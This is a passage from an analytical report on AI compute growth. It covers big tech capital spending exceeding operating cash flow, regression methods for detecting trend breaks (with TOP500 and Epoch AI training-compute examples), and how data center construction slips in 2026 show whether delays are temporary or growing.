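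### When cloud companies outspend their cash flow

The laboratories can rent so much compute because large cloud companies pay for much of it upfront. Until recently, those companies could cover the cost with cash from their operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. It projected that spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter.

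In the first nine months of 2026, five big tech companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centers, which was more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in (Ehsan (2026), *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending. They have since cut share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet has raised about $41 billion from new shares and debt.

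The pressure on cash varies by company. According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), third-quarter spending exceeded operating cash by about $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The ratings agency S&P expects the biggest cloud companies as a group to spend more than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

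None of this has slowed spending yet. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. All five companies remain profitable, since they pay for a data center at once but spread its cost over many years in their accounts.

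Further growth now depends on outside money. If spending and operating cash both keep growing at the rates Epoch AI measured, operating cash will cover about 72% of spending one year after spending overtakes it and 52% after two years. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the rest. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, takes the 7% fall in Meta's shares after its third-quarter results as a sign of growing concern about data center spending.

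If they refused, spending could grow only as fast as operating cash, by 23% a year. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so the computing power these companies buy would then grow about 1.8-fold a year. At 70% spending growth, it would grow 2.5-fold a year, which matches the current growth in AI chip sales. The match is partly luck, because other companies buy chips too and cloud companies also spend on buildings and other equipment.

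Such a slowdown would take time to affect the amount of compute in use. Companies would still receive what they had already ordered, and Anthropic would still owe money on multi-year contracts. With a two-year lead time, compute could keep growing quickly for up to two years after investors stopped paying for new projects.

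## Testing past data for a step or a bend

Past data on compute may contain a step (a shift in level) or a bend (a slowdown in growth). Forecasters can look for both with regression, which finds the line closest to a set of data points. Regression works well once there is enough data from after the change, but for some AI series that takes years.

### A regression with two extra terms

On a logarithmic chart, steady growth needs only two numbers, a starting height and a slope. Two more terms allow for a break at date T:

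log C = a + b × t + s × D + k × D × (t − T) + error

Here C is compute, t is the time in years, a is the starting height of the line, and b is its slope before the break, in orders of magnitude a year. D is 0 before the break at time T and 1 afterward, so the step size s and the change in slope k have no effect until T. The error is the distance between a data point and the line, and the scatter is the typical size of the error.

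At fourfold growth, a permanent six-month delay produces a step of −0.30 and no change in slope. A fall to threefold growth changes the slope by −0.125 without a step. If a company loses output and then makes it up, the step is negative but the line is steeper afterward.

With only a few points after the break, the estimates of s and k depend heavily on each other, because a deep step followed by a steep line fits those points almost as well as a shallow step followed by a flatter line.

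### Known and unknown break dates

Pierre Perron tested for both kinds of break in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989). His "crash" model has only the step, his "changing growth" model has only the bend, and a third model has both. Nelson and Plosser had earlier tested whether shocks to an economy are permanent, treating the Great Depression as one shock among many. Perron asked the same question but treated the 1929 crash as a one-time break and the 1973 oil shock as a bend in postwar output. He found that the remaining shocks faded in most of the series. Leaving out a large break can therefore make ordinary shocks look permanent.

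Perron's test assumes that the analyst knows the break date from outside the data. Critics objected that he had chosen 1929 and 1973 because he already knew what happened next. In a 1992 paper, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews estimated the date from the data instead, and the evidence against permanent shocks was weaker for many of the series.

Jushan Bai and Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). The method divides the series into segments in every permitted way, fits each segment separately and keeps the dates that give the smallest total squared error. It then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance could explain. Searching many dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance, so the evidence has to be stronger. For a single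 change, the usual threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three, where a standard error is the typical error of an estimate.

Each segment also needs a minimum share of the data, often 15%. With that minimum and six years of data, the method cannot find a break in the last eleven months, which is often the period a forecaster cares about most. The method assumes that errors don't accumulate as they do in a random walk. Accumulated errors can look like a break in the trend.

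### Why a standstill looks like a slowdown

While compute stands still, every measure of recent growth is low, whether the cause is temporary or permanent. Growth over the past twelve months stays low even after deliveries resume, because those months still include the standstill. The table starts from fourfold growth.

| Months since the change began | Twelve-month growth with a six-month standstill | With a lasting fall to threefold growth | With a lasting fall to twofold growth |
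|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At month 12, annual figures can't be used to tell the standstill from the fall to twofold growth, because a company that started with 100 units has 200 in both cases. Six months later, it has 400 units after the standstill but 283 with twofold growth.

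A shorter window would distinguish the standstill from the slowdown sooner. In the second half of the first year, compute doubles after the standstill but grows only 1.4-fold in the slowdown. However, short windows magnify noise. If each data point has a scatter of 0.05 orders of magnitude, or about 12%, a growth rate calculated from two points a year apart is typically wrong by a factor of 1.18. For points six months apart, the annualized rate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.38, so true growth of fourfold a year could easily be measured as 2.9-fold or 5.5-fold.

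### How long a test needs

Fitting a line to all the points after the break reduces the noise. With n evenly spaced points a year over h years and a scatter of σ, the standard error of the new slope is about:

standard error = σ × √12 ÷ (√n × h^1.5)

More years of data add points and spread them over a longer period, so doubling the number of years cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. Doubling the number of points per year cuts it by a factor of only 1.4. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the break date and the old slope, and that the errors are independent.

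Fourfold and threefold growth differ by 0.125 orders of magnitude a year. The test needs the following times for that difference to equal two standard errors.

| Data | Points per year | Scatter (orders of magnitude) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly series, low noise | 4 | 0.05 | 15 months |
| Quarterly series, higher noise | 4 | 0.1 | 2.0 years |
| Training runs, moderate noise | 10 | 0.4 | 3.7 years |
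| Training runs, measured noise | 10 | 0.7 | 5.3 years |

The last row uses Epoch AI's fits to models that were among the ten largest at release. With a break allowed, these fits have average squared errors from 0.42 for language models to 0.63 for all models. Taking square roots gives a scatter of about 0.65 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. The table uses 0.7, a factor of five. Much of this scatter is real variation, since the tenth-largest model is far smaller than the largest.

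Epoch AI's results also provide a check on the formula. For large language models, it estimates fivefold growth a year from mid-2020 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.3. With ten models a year and a scatter of 0.65, the formula gives 3.6 to 7.0. Epoch AI's interval is wider partly because it also had to estimate the break date.

With the times in the table, a real fall from fourfold to threefold growth would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too small as too large. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 25% longer, or 19 months in the first row and 6.7 years in the last.

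Correlated errors also lengthen the wait. One weak quarter for chip sales may follow another if customers are waiting for a new generation of chips. If the correlation between neighboring quarters is 0.5, the test in the first row takes nearly 22 months. With a random walk whose typical yearly shocks are 0.1 orders of magnitude, the test takes about 2.6 years, however often the forecaster collects data.

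A forecaster who is sure that there was no step can detect the bend in 37% less time, or about nine months in the first row. But if there was a step, the forecaster would mistake a one-time delay for a slowdown in growth.

Steps are easier to detect if the slope has stayed the same. A 50% drop is six times the scatter in the first row, so one quarterly figure is enough to detect it. For training runs with a scatter of 0.7, detecting even a 50% drop takes about 22 models, or more than two years of data.

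### The slowdown in the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed at solving a large set of equations. It began in 1993, so its record is long enough to show how a slowdown looks before, during and after its discovery.

The speed of the 500th and last system on the list grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year afterward. The Next Platform (2019) dates the break to the June 2008 list, when this system fell only slightly below its expected speed. Some observers blamed the recession, which would have made the slowdown temporary, but growth stayed slower after the economy recovered.

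In the June 2014 edition of TOP500's *Highlights*, the list's editors wrote that number 500 "appears to be" on a different growth path. In the November edition, they wrote that it "now clearly is". By then, more than six years after the break, the two growth rates put number 500 about 73% below its old path and two years behind it.

The statistics alone should not have taken that long. To give an idea of the noise, eight of the totals for the combined speed of all 500 systems from June 2013 to November 2026 lie close to a line of 1.4-fold annual growth, with a scatter of about 0.03 orders of magnitude. If the speed of number 500 was equally steady, the formula implies that about a year and a half of data is enough to distinguish 90% growth from 55%. But a test can show only that growth has been slower. To predict that it will stay slower, a forecaster also needs to know the cause, and here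 the recession was a plausible temporary cause.

Another reason for doubt was that the list's total kept growing at its old rate until June 2013. The slowdown in the total also took time to gain acceptance. By July 2017, the weaker growth looked like a new trend, but Feldman (2017) wrote in *TOP500 Meanderings* that there was still "no definitive cause".

In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) looked for the cause of the slowdown by splitting growth into two parts. In new systems without accelerators, speed per processor kept growing 1.45-fold a year. The number of processors per system grew 1.29-fold a year until 2008 and 1.07-fold afterward. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, which matches the new growth rate. The slowdown therefore came mainly from buyers adding processors more slowly.

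In 2019, Strohmaier attributed the buyers' behavior to a change in processors. Shrinking transistors had let chipmakers raise clock speeds without using more power, but this ended between 2005 and 2007. Extra processor cores helped less in many programs, so commercial buyers bought smaller systems or waited. Government laboratories saved up for bigger machines, which supported the total for another five years. According to The Next Platform, the average age of systems on the list rose from 7.6 months in 2008 to more than 15 in 2013.

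The table adds growth rates calculated from speeds in TOP500 (2018) and later lists.

| Series | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| System number 500 | 1.90 (1994–2008) | 1.55 (2008–2014) | 1.18 (2018–2026) |
| All 500 systems combined | 1.84 (1993–2013) | 1.40 (2013–2018) | 1.39 (2018–2026) |

Number 500's speed kept growing about 54% a year from 2014 to 2018, then its growth slowed again. A forecaster who had correctly identified the first slowdown in 2014 and assumed 55% annual growth from then on would have predicted a speed for November 2026 about ten times the actual one.

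Even in this series, growth over short periods can be misleading. The combined total rose 25% in the six months to June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and only 4.4% in the next six. The November list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, as 翁 reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026). The list's organizers link the low number to new hardware going into AI data centers instead of traditional supercomputers. Growth on the list can therefore slow while the world's computing power grows rapidly.

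### Epoch AI's tests of training compute

Epoch AI tested for breaks in training compute using AI models released from 2010 to May 2024. Its method resembles a search for one unknown break date, with at least ten AI models required on each side. It fitted a straight line, a line with a bend, and two separate lines with a gap between them, which allows both a step and a bend.

Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra terms. A score ten points lower is strong evidence for a fit, but a score two points lower means little.

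| Models | BIC, no break | BIC, bend only | BIC, step and bend | Later growth, bend only | Later growth, step and bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at release | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Same, without two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Ten largest language models at release, since June 2017 | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Epoch AI found strong evidence of a break in all three groups, but much weaker evidence about its type. With every model included, a step combined with a bend fits best. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, a bend alone scores slightly better. For language models, the two options score almost equally but give later growth of 5.0-fold or 6.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.3 over three years.

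The date of the bend is uncertain too. Without the AlphaGo systems, the best estimate is January 2018, but the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. Under an older definition, Epoch AI estimated growth of only 2.3-fold a year from 2016 to 2022.

Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown by noting that early experiments used little of the compute already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until about 10²² operations, when they began to need large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Late chips or buildings were probably not the cause. Language models went through a similar catch-up period, which ended around mid-2020 when they reached the size of the largest AI models of any kind.

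Extrapolating from one early model is a simpler check on growth after 2020. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020. Compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ by GPT-4's release in March 2023 if it had grown fourfold a year from there, and 3 × 10²⁵ if it had grown fivefold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, between the two. This supports a rate of four to five times a year but can't show where in that range the rate lies.

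### The slowdown in chip sales

The fall in chip-sales growth from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is much easier to detect. The difference is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, three times the difference between fourfold and threefold growth. Even with a scatter of 0.1, it would show up in quarterly data in about eleven months, and nearly three years have passed. Annual totals also fit the slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024.

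Two years of 2.5-fold annual growth would leave sales 83% below a trend of sixfold annual growth. This shortfall is weak evidence about delays, because the sixfold rate reflects the surge of 2023, which followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and is a poor baseline for later sales.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia's accounts up to July did not include Rubin sales. If so, sales should rise back toward the trend as Rubin shipments grow, whereas a lasting slowdown would keep them below it.

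Confirming a fall from 2.5-fold to twofold growth would take about 18 months with a scatter of 0.05, or 28 months with a scatter of 0.1. Growth at individual suppliers is less steady than total growth. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026, which would be 16-fold growth if it continued for a year, but one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

### Causes other than delay

Training compute can fall below its trend even when every chip and building arrives on time. Other series help to identify the cause.

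| Cause | Compute in the largest known run | A laboratory's total compute | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chips | Slows | Slows | Slow |
| Late buildings or power | Slows | Slows | Little change at first |
| Cheaper ways to improve models | Slows | No change | No change |
| A limit on the length of runs | Slows | No change | No change |
| Less disclosure by companies | Appears to slow | No change | No change |

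GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of data (pretraining), then improve it with further training (post-training). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the main reason for the drop was that new post-training techniques could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

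Scaling these techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time. OpenAI faced strong competition and did not want to wait. Its total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regression on OpenAI's flagship models would show a sharp drop even though its total compute was growing fast.

A shortage of chips may be one reason GPT-5 fell below the old trend in training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run of 10²⁷ operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to stay on that trend, might have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Its compute was growing quickly, but a hundredfold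 increase every two years requires tenfold annual growth, which Josh You considered unrealistic.

The most capable models also form a different series from the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, or growth of less than 1.6-fold a year. Over the same period, compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster who switches from one series to the other partway through will find a break in the trend that comes only from the switch.

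In 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend because post-training would soon become a large part of the total cost. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so a reliable estimate of that model's training compute would test the prediction.

Such estimates have become rare. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. You predicted in 2025 that no pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ until 2027. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 would put the largest run at about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. If the largest complete run, including post-training, is still below 10²⁷ by then, it will be at least 80% below that trend and about a year behind it. But a larger run could exist without any public estimate.

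Missing data can create a false bend if companies hide their largest runs and disclose smaller ones. Of 33 models that Epoch AI identified in 2025 as probably using at least 10²⁵ operations, eight had no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some others, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

GPT-4.5 shows how uncertain the figures can be. The same list puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of Grok 4's total. A few months later, Epoch AI expected the two models' training costs to be similar, which suggests that GPT-4.5 used several times more compute than listed. An error of that size at the end of a short series could easily change its slope.

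### The limit on training duration

Training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and this cannot continue indefinitely. To finish a longer run by a given date, a developer has to start earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. The useful compute from a run of T years is then proportional to:

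T ÷ 4.05ᵀ

This is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Starting any earlier loses more from using older technology than it gains from training longer. With the newer estimate that chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the best length would be about eight months.

On the current trend, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of fivefold. It would be 29% below its old trend after one year and 64% below after three.

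The effect could be larger. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Without that third, fivefold growth would fall to 2.9-fold. At the current rates of 1.4 and 5, the share would be closer to a fifth. Developers could also compensate by using more chips, either building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites.

A regression on training compute would be slow to detect this bend. With ten runs a year and a scatter of 0.7, separating fivefold from 3.6-fold growth takes almost five years, so a slowdown that began in May 2027 would not become clear until early 2032. If developers published the length of individual runs, those data would show the cause much sooner.

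## What construction schedules reveal

Construction schedules give dates for future compute, and changes to those dates can show much sooner than statistical tests whether a delay is temporary or growing. Statistical tests can take years to show whether growth has slowed because they use only compute that has already arrived.

### Comparing two versions of a schedule

The method needs an old version of a schedule and a newer one. For each milestone that appears in both versions, the forecaster subtracts the old date from the new one to get the slip, then plots the slip against the old date. The table lists three patterns the plot can show.

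| Original date | Slip if one batch is late | Slip if the schedule has shifted | Slip if the schedule is stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| In 2 years | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| In 3 years | None | 6 months | 9 months |

Only a stretching schedule lowers the growth rate.

In the last column, the slip grows by three months for every year of the original plan, a slope of 0.25. This has the same effect as adding three months to every yearly generation, which lowers fourfold growth to about threefold. For any slope m, the growth factor falls from g to:

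g^(1/(1 + m))

Developers and analysts tend to update near dates first because they have new evidence about them, so a distant date that hasn't moved may be one that nobody has checked. Small delays can also go unnoticed when dates are given only as a quarter or a year, as with Nvidia's roadmap. A site can keep its date but lose capacity, as QTS Cedar Rapids did, so the forecaster has to compare capacity as well as dates.

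Cancellations can make a schedule look better than it is. A canceled site has no new date to compare with the original, so it is left out of the average delay, which falls if that site was the most delayed. A forecaster should keep the site on the list and count its capacity as missing. But a cancellation by one company may not reduce the world's total capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene site in Texas from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and that Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

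New projects can also hide delays. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, and a year later Epoch AI covered 99. Total capacity in the database would have risen over that year even if every original site had been late. To measure delays, a forecaster has to follow the same sites from one version to the next. New sites help show whether other projects have made up for those delays.

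### Five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach one gigawatt during 2026. That forecast used total facility power, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's newer figures give IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, so they need converting to compare with the forecast.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for other owners, unless there is better evidence. The table uses 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts of facility power per building.

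| Site | Date expected in November 2025 | Latest evidence | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW by late March 2026 | Up to 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW by mid-June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.76 GW in late November 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81 GW in late November 2026; 1 GW projected for January 2027 | At least 8 months |
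| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.18 GW in November 2026 (estimated) | About 4 months |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt on time, but three probably reached it before the end of the year. The delays for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are upper limits, since each site could have passed a gigawatt some weeks before Epoch AI recorded it.

Fairwater Atlanta may be smaller than expected rather than late. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case from the start. Its capacity doubled in June 2026, but in September Epoch AI listed no further expansion before August 2027. If the June capacity is what Epoch AI had expected in March, it arrived three months late and the site was never going to reach a gigawatt.

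Prometheus is behind schedule. In September, Epoch AI projected that it would have 785 megawatts of IT power by the end of October, but by late November its estimate was only 676 megawatts. The January 2027 date in the table comes from the September projection, so it may slip again.

Abilene started late and then sped up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first two of its eight buildings to September and December 2025. The next pair took until May 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1. The gaps between pairs shrank from five months to less than four and then to less than two. But the November date is an extrapolation from satellite images, and Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings.

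Even estimates of past dates can change. In April, Epoch AI thought four buildings at Abilene were already running. It later concluded that only two had been running, because Oracle had said on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational.

### Did later dates move more?

The five dates for reaching a gigawatt fall within six months, too short a period to show a growth rate. In its November 2025 announcement, Epoch AI also expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be finished by September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April, about a month late, but Epoch AI now expects the last buildings in May 2028, eight months late. The same announcement gave January 2028 as the opening date for Meta's Hyperion, which has since moved by almost a year.

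Without Fairwater Atlanta, seven dates remain. Slips average about four months for the five dates in 2026 and ten months for the two later ones. A straight line fitted to all seven has a slope of about 0.34, which would reduce fourfold growth to about 2.8-fold.

This is thin evidence that the schedule is stretching. The slope depends on just two distant dates, both still projections. Without Hyperion, which has to wait for new power plants, the slope falls to 0.27. The dates also mark different kinds of milestone, such as a site's opening or its completion.

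Changes during the summer of 2026 look different. The next table compares Epoch AI's schedules from June and September.

| Milestone | Date in June version | Date in September version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, next expansion | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months later |
| Goodnight (Google), first phase | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months later |
| Goodnight, second phase | August 2026 | February 2027 | 6 months later |
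| Google New Albany, next expansion | December 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months earlier |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, next expansion | February 2027 | February 2027 | None |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 | None |
| New Carlisle, later expansion | March 2028 | March 2028 | None |

In the table, only near-term dates changed between the two versions, and one of them moved forward. Many other dates are identical. On its own, the table would suggest that a batch is late at a few sites and that later compute is still on schedule.

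That conclusion would be premature. Hyperion's delay of almost a year appeared only after September, so its unchanged date before then did not show whether the site was on time. New Carlisle's 2028 expansion could also be delayed, or Amazon could finish it on time despite this year's delay.

### The later Stargate sites

Abilene is the first site in Stargate, a $500 billion data center program led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at six more American sites.

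| Site | Planned facility power | Completion projected in April 2026 | State of construction in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q4 2028 | Roofing on first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2028 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q4 2028 | Steel frame and roofing on first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q4 2028 | Foundations |
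| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2028 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared |

Five sites totaling 8.1 gigawatts share a completion quarter. These dates are too coarse for month-to-month comparisons, so the first buildings are more useful for that purpose.

The developer at Shackelford planned to hand over the first building in late 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected chips to be running there in January 2027, but its September schedule listed no capacity at the site before August 2027. The first phase has probably slipped by at least seven months. The September schedule also included a date for Lordstown for the first time, with 214 megawatts of IT power due in March 2027.

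### The dispute over delays in 2026

Most of the public argument about delays in 2026 comes from three firms that count different things.

| Firm | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 110 projects due in 2025 | 26% late; another 10% quietly changed their dates |
| Sightline Climate | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026, in 140 projects | 30–50% likely to be late |
| SynMax | American sites under construction and due in 2026 | About 40% at risk of slipping more than three months |
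| SemiAnalysis | Its own forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026 | Changed by about 1% for cloud companies' own sites and under 5% for leased ones |

In February, Sightline Climate, an energy data company now called Currence, estimated that only 5 of the 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due in 2026 were under construction. The other 11 had been announced but showed no sign of construction, although a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

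Reports differ on what Sightline's 2025 percentage measures. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) describes it as a share of projects, while *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes it as a share of capacity. The two shares could differ because delays were most common among smaller and newer developers, as Latitude Media reported. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that over half of projects faced delays in 2025, about twice Sightline's share. JLL, a property services company, may define delays more broadly, including those during construction that didn't change the opening date.

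Even under Sightline's pessimistic estimate, more capacity will open in 2026 than in 2025. Nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, a record. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 is late, 8 gigawatts will open, a third more than the year before. If 30% is late, about 11 gigawatts will open, nearly twice as much as in 2025. These figures cover all large data centers, not only those for AI.

SynMax looked for land clearing, foundations and other signs of progress in satellite images, then checked its findings against permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* gives Shackelford as an example. In images from early April, workers had cleared six plots but had begun visible work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

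Part of this disagreement is about the original plan. Tom's Hardware describes the whole 1.4-gigawatt campus as due in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, only the first building was due then, and the rest were due by the end of 2028. If Epoch AI is right, measuring the whole campus against the 2026 date would count nine of the ten buildings as late even if construction were on schedule.

Bloomberg had reported a version of the Sightline estimate for the United States, with 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and 5 under construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity, disputed both figures in June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued that the 12 gigawatts included speculative projects with no realistic chance of opening that year, and that the 5 was far too low. By their count,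 the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves.

One example is Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Texas. Its developer announced that 300 megawatts would open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. A database built from announcements would count those megawatts as late. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, or leaves them out.

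This is a good criticism of the claim that half of the industry's real capacity is late, but it doesn't show that construction is on time. SemiAnalysis measures changes in its own forecast, which already assumed that some developers would miss their targets. If a developer promises a building for March and SemiAnalysis expects it in September, the building can be six months late without changing the forecast. The figures also cover only the six months before June, and they are totals, so early sites can offset late ones.

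A year-end total also doesn't show delays within the year. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and probably Abilene reached a gigawatt months late but before the end of 2026. In late November, the five sites that Epoch AI had expected to reach a gigawatt had about 5.7 gigawatts of facility power between them. That is more than the 5 gigawatts they would have had at one gigawatt each, even though two were still below one gigawatt. So most large sites can be late while the year-end total hardly changes.

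All three firms sell data, and each benefits if customers believe that public announcements are unreliable. SemiAnalysis also has an interest in discrediting cheaper databases. It has identified some real delays. Before CoreWeave reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis warned that the developer Core Scientific would miss a target of delivering 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of the year. The sites included a campus in Denton, Texas, where Epoch AI puts IT power at 67 megawatts at the end of 2025 and 262 megawatts by July 2026. But SemiAnalysis also counts its forecast of CoreWeave's capacity at the end of 2026 as a success because it matches CoreWeave's own guidance, even though neither had come true by June.

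Results since September support parts of both positions. Oracle delivered more of Abilene, and New Carlisle completed the expansion that had been delayed from June to October. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt late but still passed the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier for 2026. Prometheus and Hyperion fell further behind. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two laboratories were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet immediate demand while gigawatt projects lagged. Replacing one gigawatt would take 33 to 50 such sites.

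A final comparison has to wait until 2026 is over. Patrizio's July article has the same main figures that Sightline published in February, so it is not an update.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, is expanding into a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey. In March 2025, the campus's developer, DataOne, set targets for the first 100 megawatts. The table compares those targets with dates from Knuhtsen and colleagues and, for the last row, Epoch AI.

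| Capacity | Target | Actual date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| 100 MW | December 2025 | Still at 50 MW in mid-July 2026 | More than 6 months |

DataOne had no record of building data centers in the United States. It planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts, but late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The building's shell then went up quickly, but installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer. In September 2025 an executive said the 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered, but satellite images at the time showed cooling equipment for only half of it.

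In June 2025, DataOne moved the first delivery to August, which looked like a one-month slip. A forecaster who then shifted all the targets by a month would have been far too optimistic. The slip at least doubled between the first and last targets, which were only five months apart.

The first 50 megawatts still took only 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues consider very fast for the industry. The delay came mainly from an unrealistic plan. A forecaster who had used typical build times (usually under two years for the largest sites) instead of the developer's targets would not have counted the first phase as late.

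### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

The Stargate site in Doña Ana County was due to start operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect no power there until 2029, because each solution to the site's power problem required another approval.

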